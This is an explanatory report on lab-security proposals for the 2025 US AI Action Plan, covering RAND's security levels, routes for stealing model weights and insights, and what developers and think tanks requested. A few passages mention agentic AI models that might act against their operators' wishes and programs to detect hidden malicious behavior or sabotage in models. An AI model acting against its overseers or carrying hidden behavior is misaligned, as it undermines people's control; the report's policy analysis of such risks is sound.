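# Lab security proposals for the 2025 US AI Action Plan and what the final plan adopted

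## Lab security and the call for proposals in early 2025

The AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's main statement of federal policy on artificial intelligence. The White House published it on July 23, 2025, as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", after a public call for proposals that ran from February 6 to March 15. Some of the companies, think tanks and advocacy groups that responded wrote about lab security, which means protecting frontier developers from theft, espionage and sabotage. Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

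By early 2025, people discussing AI lab security shared a set of terms that came mostly from one report. The federal government had also begun to develop a policy on lab security, mostly under the Biden administration, which had just left office.

### What a thief would want

A lab's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND (2024), a policy research organization, published a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues on protecting them. The report argues that someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of the chips, data and research needed to reproduce the model. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words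 or pieces of words). The developer cannot monitor or restrict what the thief does with the model. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked, and cited press coverage of leaks at Meta and Mistral.

Labs also hold algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* as the new techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief one working model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Insights are also harder to guard because they can be passed on in conversation, whereas a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which gives a defender some chance of noticing that they are being copied out. Experts at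 a workshop the researchers held in May 2025 thought that even an insight as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Training data also matters, but RAND considered it a less important target. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have less exclusive control over it.

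### The routes in

For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights and found real-world precedents for the vast majority.

The familiar route is network intrusion, in which attackers exploit outdated software, steal passwords, or use "zero-days", flaws still unknown to the vendor. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

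A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail a lab employee who already has access, or get its own candidate hired. The experts disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Attackers can also get in through vendors who hold sensitive information, equipment the lab buys, or outside code that its engineers build into their own systems. Physical attacks range from using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device to an armed break-in. Spending on one of these defenses does not make up for neglecting another, so a lab with superb network defenses can still lose its model weights to a bribed engineer.

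RAND's list also includes distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone who can query the stronger model can copy some of its ability this way, without breaking in.

Human routes matter more for insights. Participants in the 2025 workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, which means recruiting and cultivating people, as the most serious threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to former employees, conference talks and casual conversation as routes that a firewall can't block.

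### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used part of RAND's 2024 report is a scale that sorts attackers into five classes by staff, time, money and access, and describes the security a system would need to withstand each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
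| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Insider-threat program, restricted software interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
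| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

Each level includes everything below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 is larger than it looks because SL2 does not address insider threats, which RAND called one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL4, the defender stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. This is the reason for the call for confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data and weights encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing them. In mid-2024, RAND considered this technology promising but not ready for production.

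RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. No off-the-shelf product could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. SL5 is the important part of the scale for policy because a company cannot reach it simply by buying security products.

RAND acknowledged weaknesses in the scale and offered the levels as benchmarks rather than as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the opinion that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the opinion that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. A proposal for "SL5" therefore identifies the adversary clearly, but the measures it would require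 are much less settled.

Labs do not publish their security levels, and estimates for early 2025 are personal judgments. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most labs at SL2 to SL3, and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Both estimates use RAND's scale, so they date from 2024 or later, but neither is a measurement taken on a particular date. Progress since then appears modest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised the stakes of theft, places frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is not enough to stop a well-resourced state.

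### Why theft bears on export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available there for training. A model's weights are the product of that training, which for GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years, according to an estimate cited by RAND. A thief who copies the weights of such a model gets the result of training on chips that the thief's country could not buy.

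Stolen insights have a similar but slower effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, gaining two years of a rival's techniques would be equivalent to having roughly eight times as many chips. They give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on about a tenth of the computing power. The example supports the point that better technique can substitute for hardware, but they do not present it as a case of stolen insights. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for one final training run, which excludes earlier research, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

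Theft only partly makes up for a lack of chips. Running a stolen model for millions of users takes a great many chips, and using a stolen training recipe takes more, so export controls still have some effect after a theft. But a government that restricts chips without securing the labs protects one input to the models while leaving the models themselves easy to steal.

### Federal policy from October 2024 to January 2025

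President Biden addressed spying on AI companies in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on October 24, 2024. According to the memorandum, foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage as methods competitors had used before.

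Biden gave the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities that would make agencies better at spotting threats to the AI industry. ODNI had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could compromise them. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or "critical technical artifacts", meaning items that would make powerful AI substantially cheaper to recreate or use. According to Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*, Biden also instructed agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information.

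The timing hindered this work because both deadlines fell after Biden left office. The 90-day deadline was January 22, 2025, two days after his term ended, and the 180-day deadline was in late April.

On January 14, 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three federal sites to lease to companies for frontier AI data centers. The order defines "lab-security measures" as steps against physical, cyber or other threats to a data center's operation or to the integrity of what it stores, or against unauthorized access.

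Applicants for leases had to submit a lab-security plan, including rules on who and what could enter, and the departments would weigh security when choosing among them. Leases would bind the winners to technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, explicitly including the security of model weights. Leaseholders would also have to disclose their investors and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk. Within a year, the Secretary of Defense was to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware on Defense Department sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations would draw on the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The Department of Energy would apply substantively the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

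This was the closest federal policy had come to binding security rules for labs, but it applied only to labs that wanted to build on federal land.

Much of the technical work would have fallen to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under the 2024 memorandum, AISI was the government's main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing, before or after release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy handled classified tests of cyber and nuclear risks. AISI tested what a model could do, not how well a company guarded it. Executive Order 14141 assigned AISI to write security guidelines for training and operating frontier models, which would have expanded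 its role in lab security.

President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and that day revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI from October 2023. Biden had issued the memorandum to carry out one of that order's directives, and the security standards for federal sites were to draw on guidelines developed under the order. On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days and put the president's science and technology assistant, the White House AI and crypto czar and the National Security Advisor in charge of it. AISI's position was uncertain, so Anthropic and others argued for keeping the institute, as Just Security reported in its roundup of the submissions. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

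### What the government asked

The National Science Foundation issued the call for proposals on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was published in the Federal Register on February 6, 2025 (90 FR 9088), as *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). It invited anyone, including companies, universities, and state and tribal governments, to name the "highest priority policy actions" for the plan. The stated aims were to sustain American dominance in AI and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation.

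The notice's list of about twenty suggested topics covered security in general terms. It included cybersecurity, national security and defense, export controls, and data privacy and security throughout an AI system's life, "to include security against AI model attacks". That last phrase covers attempts to trick or corrupt a model, and can also cover theft. The notice did not mention model weights, espionage or insiders, so respondents who wrote about protecting labs from foreign intelligence services raised the subject on their own initiative.

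Each person or organization could send one response of at most 15 pages, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on March 15. Every response had to state that it contained no confidential or proprietary information. A lab could hardly describe its own breaches or weak points under that rule, so the submissions are better evidence of what labs wanted from the government than of how secure the labs were. Respondents also had to agree that officials could reuse their text "without attribution". Where wording in the final plan resembles a submission, officials may have taken it from that submission, from another respondent with the same idea, or from their own earlier work, and they had no obligation to say which.

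## What AI developers proposed in March 2025

NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, collected the responses to the government's call for proposals and says 10,068 were posted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon responded, as did the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are those six companies. Anthropic devoted a section to lab security. OpenAI and Google included a few security requests in arguments about state laws, exports and government purchasing. The Forum made no specific request about protecting model weights.

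### Anthropic's eight requests

Anthropic (2025) sent its ten-page submission on March 6. The company expected AI systems to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and it wanted the government to treat them as a critical national asset. Its case for protecting labs rests largely on the warning that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of export controls. It asked the government for eight things.

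Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels between AI labs and the Intelligence Community (IC), the US intelligence agencies. A lab's security team can see attacks on its own network but usually knows little about who is planning the next one, and an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has targeted a lab but have no approved way to warn it. Anthropic compared the channels to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies in an industry such as banking or electricity share reports of threats. Unclassified warnings can reach every engineer who needs them but tend to leave out how the government knows, which classified warnings can include for a much smaller audience. Anthropic wanted information to flow in both directions and to cover malicious use of AI models, especially by foreign actors. Labs are well placed to notice this misuse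 because it happens on their own services.

Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances for people in industry, because lab staff need clearances to read what comes through a classified channel.

Anthropic wanted frontier developers and intelligence agencies to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities together, with help from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Developers can test how good a foreign model is once it is public, while agencies can learn about unannounced models and chip purchases. Anthropic also wanted foreign AI development to become a top priority for intelligence collection and analysis, which would determine how many people the agencies assigned to it. The stated purposes were strategic warning and support for export controls. Better knowledge of a foreign program might also show which labs it is targeting or whether its models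 use stolen technology, though neither proposal would stop a break-in. Anthropic was partly asking the new administration to finish the review of intelligence priorities that President Biden had ordered in October 2024.

Anthropic directed its two most technical requests at NIST. The first was for cyber and physical security standards written for the chip clusters that labs use to train models and run them for users. A NIST standard could turn benchmarks such as RAND's security levels into requirements that auditors can check and labs can write into their contracts with data center owners. Anthropic did not say which class of attacker the standards should protect against. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract makes them binding.

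Anthropic also asked NIST for technical standards for confidential computing, which protects model weights while they are in use. A lab can encrypt its weights in storage and as they travel across a network, but a conventional chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. An intruder or rogue administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing isolates that memory, even from the administrator. A common standard would help because chipmakers, cloud companies and labs must all implement their parts correctly for this to work. It would also have given suppliers of this still immature technology a common specification to follow.

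Strong security is expensive and slows researchers down. The lab bears the whole burden, while much of the damage from a theft would fall on the country. In its procurement request, Anthropic proposed "meaningful incentives" in the form of security requirements for AI systems that support federal work, so that a lab would have to improve its security to win government business. But the same model usually serves commercial customers too. A lab could guard the government's copy of the weights more closely than the commercial copy, and a thief would target the commercial one. The requirements would protect the model only if they covered every copy, and Anthropic did not say whether they should.

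Anthropic's last request was for a study by the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Director of National Intelligence. They would examine what advanced security requirements "may become appropriate" for "highly agentic models", meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent that writes code inside a lab has some of an employee's access, and an outsider might hijack it or it might act against its operators' wishes. Anthropic wrote of "sufficient control over" these models as well as their security, which suggests that it had both dangers in mind. This was the most forward-looking item on the list and the most tentative, since it asked only for a study.

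In a summary on its website, Anthropic singled out the classified channels, the clearances and the standards for AI infrastructure. A lab can't get these without the government. It can't, for example, clear its own staff to read classified intelligence.

Anthropic did not ask for help with insider threats, which RAND saw as one of the biggest risks. Such help could have included screening job applicants or investigating an employee whom a foreign service may have recruited. Anthropic wanted security clearances to make collaboration easier, although the background checks would also screen some staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not mention distillation, which is copying a model through its outputs, although reports of malicious use could include attempts at it.

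### Keeping AISI and restricting the export of weights

Two requests elsewhere in the submission bear on lab security. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements the institute had signed with AI companies to test their models. Fortune (2025) reported that mass firings had already hit both the institute and NIST hard. Anthropic also wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and wanted the government to have the classified computing facilities needed to run them.

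Such tests can show what a thief would gain from stealing a model's weights, and so which models deserve the most expensive protection, though they do not make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It had confirmed this in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Anthropic had also tested DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about biological weapons even when the intent was clearly malicious, though Anthropic did not consider R1 itself a national security danger.

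Anthropic also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" but did not say which weights. Under such a restriction, a company would need a license to send the weights to a foreign data center or customer. The Commerce Department had already included a control of this kind, for the most powerful closed models, in its January 2025 Diffusion Rule, which also sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. The four measures Anthropic detailed under the same heading all concern chips, smuggling and enforcement.

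Export restrictions can keep law-abiding companies from storing model weights where theft or seizure is easier, though they do nothing to stop a thief. In its section on energy, Anthropic noted that some authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies with cheap electricity. It warned that storing weights in such a country could expose them to theft and the company to coercion. This was one of its arguments for building 50 gigawatts of new power for AI in the United States by 2027.

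### OpenAI's voluntary partnership

OpenAI's March 13 submission is 15 pages long and has no section on lab security. The announcement (OpenAI, 2025) described five strategies, covering regulation, exports, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. The submission's security proposals are spread across these strategies.

The main proposal in OpenAI's submission was a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government (Lehane, 2025). The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, "perhaps by reimagining" AISI, and companies would get a single "front door" to the whole national security bureaucracy. Companies would keep the government informed about their models' risks and abilities, and agencies would set up secure sites for testing the models. In return, the government would coordinate standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models,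 and give companies tools and classified threat intelligence to help them deal with dangers including "economic espionage by China". The intelligence sharing resembles Anthropic's request for a classified channel.

In return, Lehane asked for easier access to government contracts, strong protection for information that companies shared, and protection from liability. The liability protection would include exemption from state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. The bill dealt mainly with catastrophic harm from AI, but it would also have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorized access. OpenAI was therefore asking for exemption from state laws that could include lab security rules, and offering a voluntary program instead. Lehane acknowledged that only Congress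 could override the states.

Fortune also described the proposal as a trade, and noted that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for such testing under Biden. By that account, OpenAI was offering to continue an existing commitment in exchange for new benefits.

OpenAI was more specific about security abroad. Lehane wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the top one, which would have no cap on computing power. Data centers in those countries could then be required to avoid Chinese-made equipment, have no ties to bottom-tier countries' military or intelligence services, and maintain continuously updated controls on "cybersecurity, model weight security, and personnel security". Countries with a record of letting chips leak to China would face further safeguards, such as mechanisms built into the hardware. The mention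 of personnel security is the closest OpenAI or Anthropic came to addressing insider threats, and it applies to foreign sites. Lehane did not ask for equivalent rules for data centers in the United States, where OpenAI did most of its work.

OpenAI was lukewarm about restricting exports of model weights. It argued that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against the need to spread American models faster than Chinese ones. Anthropic had strongly recommended such controls a week earlier.

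Lehane also asked for faster facility clearances for labs that support national security work. A facility clearance allows a company, rather than an individual, to take on classified work, and Lehane wrote that getting one could take a year or longer. He wanted the clearances so that labs could build custom models for the government, trained on classified data. The clearances would also have helped with threat intelligence, but he did not make that argument.

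### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's submission (2025), also dated March 13, does not mention model weights. Google summarized its priorities as investment in AI, government adoption, and policies abroad that favor innovation. Its lab security proposals are mostly in one paragraph about critical infrastructure and cybersecurity.

Google proposed joint research with the government on data center security, chip security and confidential computing. The request on confidential computing complements Anthropic's, because a standard would be of little use until research solved the remaining technical problems. Google also suggested pilot projects that build on the AI Cyber Challenge, a Defense Department competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws, and asked for "expanded threat sharing" to disrupt both attacks on AI and attackers' use of it. It suggested that NIST lead on security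 protocols for frontier models, along with voluntary tests and research on making models resistant to tampering. Google did not specify what the protocols should protect or against whom.

Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed Microsoft's requests as cybersecurity for AI applications, protection against AI fraud, support for NIST and faster permits for data centers. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*, written after the government released the comments on April 24, added the use of AI in defense and cybersecurity. Neither article mentions any request from Microsoft about protecting labs or their weights. According to Fortune, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used a blog post to call for more resources to enforce the Diffusion Rule's requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centers abroad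 that the US government had certified as trusted and secure. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting time on such chips through small operators in Asia and the Middle East that ask their customers few questions.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, which quoted Meta's submission, reported that most of it defended open models. Meta argued that export controls on them would take the United States "out of that race" and leave DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to set the standard. PYMNTS reported that Meta also argued open models are more secure and better suited to national security work. Neither outlet described a request to protect labs from theft. A company that publishes its weights has less reason to ask for such protection, although its unreleased models and research could still be stolen.

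Anthropic did not say whether "certain model weights" included open ones, and its position would conflict with Meta's only if they did. A license requirement based on a model's capability could make it illegal for Meta to publish its most capable models, but one limited to closed models would not affect Llama.

### The Frontier Model Forum

All six companies backed the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Response* (2025), dated March 14, asked the government to invest in the science of measuring what AI models can do, in methods for managing their risks, and in experts on the relevant dangers. It asked for government specialists to continue testing models on a voluntary basis, before and after release, with test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. It also asked for closer work with foreign institutes that test AI, including Britain's AI Security Institute, and better coordination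 among US national security agencies.

The Frontier Model Forum made no specific request about protecting weights, although it had a team working on "securing frontier AI models and systems". It also didn't ask for threat intelligence, clearances or standards for data centers. It recommended that government agencies share information with each other, whereas Anthropic wanted intelligence to reach the labs. This is most likely because a joint submission contains what every member can accept. Testing suits both companies that publish their weights and companies that guard them, but a call to keep weights secret would have been awkward for Meta, which published its weights.

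The most detailed requests on lab security came from a single company. Other developers partly supported its requests on threat sharing, confidential computing and clearances, but there was very little support for those on physical security or the top intelligence priorities.

### Help wanted and obligations accepted

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Forum all wanted the government to do more for AI companies, but none proposed a law requiring American labs to protect their weights to a defined level. This was partly because the administration had asked for ways to avoid burdensome requirements. Platformer, whose author disclosed having a partner who worked at Anthropic, argued that the company was presenting AI risks as national security issues so that the administration would listen.

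Anthropic went furthest toward accepting obligations. Besides the procurement requirements, it wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them, though the government first needed the ability to gather that evidence. This possible duty was to test models, not to guard them. Anthropic also wanted the administration to "encourage", rather than require, companies to share more about how they prevent theft and to move toward a common standard of disclosure.

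Google opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. Just Security identified this as one of Google's main positions on security. Google and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to, because a lab could describe its defenses to the government in confidence without publishing anything useful to a thief. OpenAI's request for strong protection of shared information suggests the same arrangement. The remaining dispute is whether a company may decline to take part.

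Google argued that if governments impose duties on high-risk AI, whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it. It used this principle to argue that developers should not be liable when customers misuse their models. The same principle would make the developer, or the cloud company that runs its servers, responsible for how model weights are stored, but Google did not make that argument.

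The developers differed most over government purchasing. Anthropic saw it as a way to raise security. It wanted faster procurement with "rigorous security and reliability standards", and suggested that the Defense Department and ODNI jointly work out how to combine the two. Lehane treated the existing security rules mainly as an obstacle. He wrote that approval under FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services, took 12 to 18 months, against one to three months for commercial equivalents, with no clear evidence that it protected government data any better. OpenAI wanted a faster route based on criteria such as American incorporation, a commercial security audit and a recent test by outside hackers, with fixes for every problem the test found. It also suggested that agencies could get a temporary waiver to try AI tools on real data while the supplier remained under continuous monitoring.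 These proposals would not necessarily weaken security, since a slow approval process can be a poor test of it, but they would give the government less leverage over how labs protect their models.

The firmest obligations that OpenAI and Microsoft supported were conditions for receiving American chips outside the United States. These conditions would have covered the two companies' own foreign data centers as well as those of other operators. In exchange, the two companies would have gained access to more markets.

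Google has since become more open to formal oversight in the United States. In a later policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, it suggested a frontier AI regulatory organization that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. One model for this organization was the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets mandatory cyber and physical security standards for the power grid.

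## What think tanks, safety organizations and open-model advocates proposed

AI developers asked the government for help and mostly avoided proposing duties for themselves. Several think tanks and nonprofits wanted to attach conditions to that help, and some specified how strong a lab's defenses should be. Other groups wanted the plan to promote open models, whose weights anyone can download, or to protect people's rights.

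### Why a lab might choose weak security

The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, argued that AI companies were spending too little on security to keep out state hackers, and called this a market failure. In its view, leading developers take the national security risks of their models seriously, but they are racing one another to build better ones. A developer that pays for defenses against China's best state-backed hackers has less time and money for research, so it risks falling behind rivals that don't pay.

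Suppose two labs would both prefer that both be well defended. Each can still do better by skimping on security, because it gains a lead if the other lab pays for strong defenses and avoids falling behind if the other skimps too. Both therefore end up poorly defended. Even a lab with no competitors would probably spend too little on security, since much of the damage from a theft would fall on the country.

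IFP did not estimate what such security would cost or how much it would slow a lab down, but METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) gives IFP's argument some support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quoted a safety policy in which Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the policy's protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. METR also noted that, according to executives' statements, major developers could not yet keep out hostile states, although some had promised that level of security once their models were capable enough to require it. These promises suggest that competition does not drive out all concern for security, but a lab that waits to see what its rivals do is behaving much as IFP's argument implies.

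### Faster permits in exchange for security

IFP wanted to make strong security a sensible commercial decision. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return, AI and computing firms would have to make security commitments. The government would choose places where land and power were easiest to obtain, such as federal land, retired coal sites and areas with existing nuclear plants. Agencies would help finance new power plants and use emergency and national security exemptions to shorten environmental reviews. They would also use the Defense Production Act to give the projects priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers.

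For the most advanced sites, IFP wanted the government to adapt four existing sets of rules:

- NIST SP 800-171 covers sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers.
- Level 3 of the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds protections against advanced attackers, and government assessors check them.
- FedRAMP High is for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data.
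- FIPS 140-3 is for the hardware and software that encrypt data.

Officials wrote these rules mainly to protect government data, which is a different task from protecting the weights of a model that runs on thousands of chips. IFP acknowledged that the rules were incomplete and not well targeted against the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wanted the government to help companies directly with security design, monitoring, supply chains, hardware research and penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. The government would also help screen personnel, which could reduce the insider threat that developers had largely left out of their requests.

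Whether the exchange would correct the incentive depends on what a developer could get without it. A lab gains from joining if it saves more months on permits and power than it loses to tighter security. That is plausible for clusters of this size because they are very hard to power. But a rival that found enough power elsewhere could build with weaker security and keep its advantage. The government would also lose much of its bargaining power if it sped up permits for everyone without conditions.

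Another weakness is that a developer would receive most of the benefit before its site opened but would have to pay for security for as long as the site ran. The government would need continuing leverage over the company, such as a lease or loan it could end, and someone to inspect the site. IFP did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that let its security lapse.

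The zones would also share a weakness with Anthropic's procurement proposal, because a lab that trains a model in a zone will usually copy the weights to other data centers to serve customers. The exchange would therefore work best if the commitments covered the whole company, but IFP described them mainly as conditions for the infrastructure.

A rule for all American developers would address the rivalry between them more directly, because each would bear a similar burden. It could still slow them relative to foreign competitors, and the administration had asked for ways to avoid burdensome requirements. IFP's proposed exchange was closer to President Biden's approach in January 2025, when he made a lab-security plan a condition of leasing federal land for AI data centers.

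Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wanted to use federal land in the same way, along with government contracts. It proposed that intelligence agencies offer frontier labs regular penetration tests and then help fix the weaknesses found. The tests would be voluntary, except for labs that leased federal sites or wanted defense or other sensitive contracts. Unlike a list of required measures, a realistic test shows how the defenses perform against a skilled attacker, but a lab can pass and still have a weakness that the testers missed.

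*IST Comments to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law so that labs could cooperate on security. Labs face many of the same expensive problems, such as designing secure buildings and restricting information internally without slowing research. Solving them together would make security cheaper for each lab. If all the labs also adopted the same standard at the same time, none would fall behind the others, which would address IFP's concern without a subsidy. This would work only if every major lab joined, and officials would have to keep the companies from using the exemption to limit competition in other ways.

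### Standards for stopping state hackers

Anthropic and Google had asked for security standards or protocols without saying which attackers these should stop. Several outside groups used RAND's security levels to be more precise. The most specific request came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research nonprofit. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed that NIST write model-weight security standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5, the two levels meant to defend against leading states.

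IAPS also asked for research into the technology needed to meet these standards. Without that research, an SL5 standard would have had little practical effect, because no lab could yet meet it. NIST would also have had to either settle some of the disputes among RAND's experts about the two levels or describe the goal and leave the methods open.

IAPS wanted a NIST standard to cover algorithms and training data as well as weights. Algorithms would be harder to protect than weights, which IAPS called "uniquely defensible" in a later report, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. People can pass on an algorithm in conversation, so a standard would need to address whom a lab hires, what its researchers tell one another and what they publish. Such rules could slow research considerably.

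IFP proposed that the Defense Department build and operate a pilot AI cluster at SL4. According to IFP, no AI training data center had reached that level, although one could probably do so within a few years. The government already had highly secure data centers for classified work, but they lacked the performance and scale of an AI cluster, which has specialized chips, a fast internal network and heavy cooling. The department would use the pilot to test access controls and monitoring and to develop military uses of AI.

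The government would pay for the first attempt, and private labs could copy what worked. Some lessons might not apply to them, because a military cluster can limit its users to a small group with security clearances, while a commercial lab has to offer its models to millions of people over the internet.

Some of the missing technology is hardware. IFP reported that confidential computing was available for whole racks of Nvidia's latest chips but was not yet robust enough to protect an entire cluster. An attacker with physical access might also open a chip, or work out what data it was processing from its electromagnetic emissions. IFP proposed a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that would not slow the chips much, and suggested that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could run it. It also wanted NIST to gather existing hardware security standards and find the gaps. METR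 suggested a larger project in which the government and the biggest American cloud companies would jointly develop special-purpose secure hardware and data centers.

The Institute for Security and Technology aimed for SL5 but did not want labs to adopt it immediately. It was leading an SL5 Task Force, with input from frontier labs, so that a lab could reach SL5 within one to three months of deciding to. The task force was studying likely attacks, planning the necessary technology, building prototypes of critical components and estimating the loss of productivity. The institute wanted the government to support this preparation and leave the decision to the labs, which it thought might want to make the change within one or two years. By the time the institute published its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders*, the task force had developed an initial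 SL5 standard.

This approach would spare labs the cost of SL5 until the danger justified it. But it relies on each lab to recognize when that happens, and if IFP is right about the incentives, labs will tend to wait too long. Tightening security also does nothing about weights that have already been stolen.

The institute worried about sabotage as well as theft. It expected AI systems to begin automating AI research as early as late 2025 and "quite likely" in 2026. An intruder could then make small, hidden changes whose effects would grow as the systems built on one another's work. To detect tampering, IAPS wanted to expand TrojAI, a program at the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, that studies hidden malicious behavior in AI models. It also proposed adversarial tests at every stage of a model's development.

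The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, made a more general request. In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) recommended that the government work with companies to "uplift security requirements" for AI labs and data centers to prevent adversaries from stealing American AI technology or interfering with it. In November 2024, CNAS (2024) had recommended data center security standards "proportionate to emerging risks", which it wanted companies to develop with AI safety institutes, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

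### Warnings, monitoring and sector status

Labs with better defenses would still lack enough information about their attackers. IAPS argued that even the best-funded companies might already be unable to counter state operations alone. It wanted the government to designate "AI and Advanced Computing" as a critical infrastructure sector that would include AI developers, large cloud companies and chipmakers. As the lead agency, DHS would provide services and technical help, and intelligence agencies would prioritize identifying foreign efforts to target the sector.

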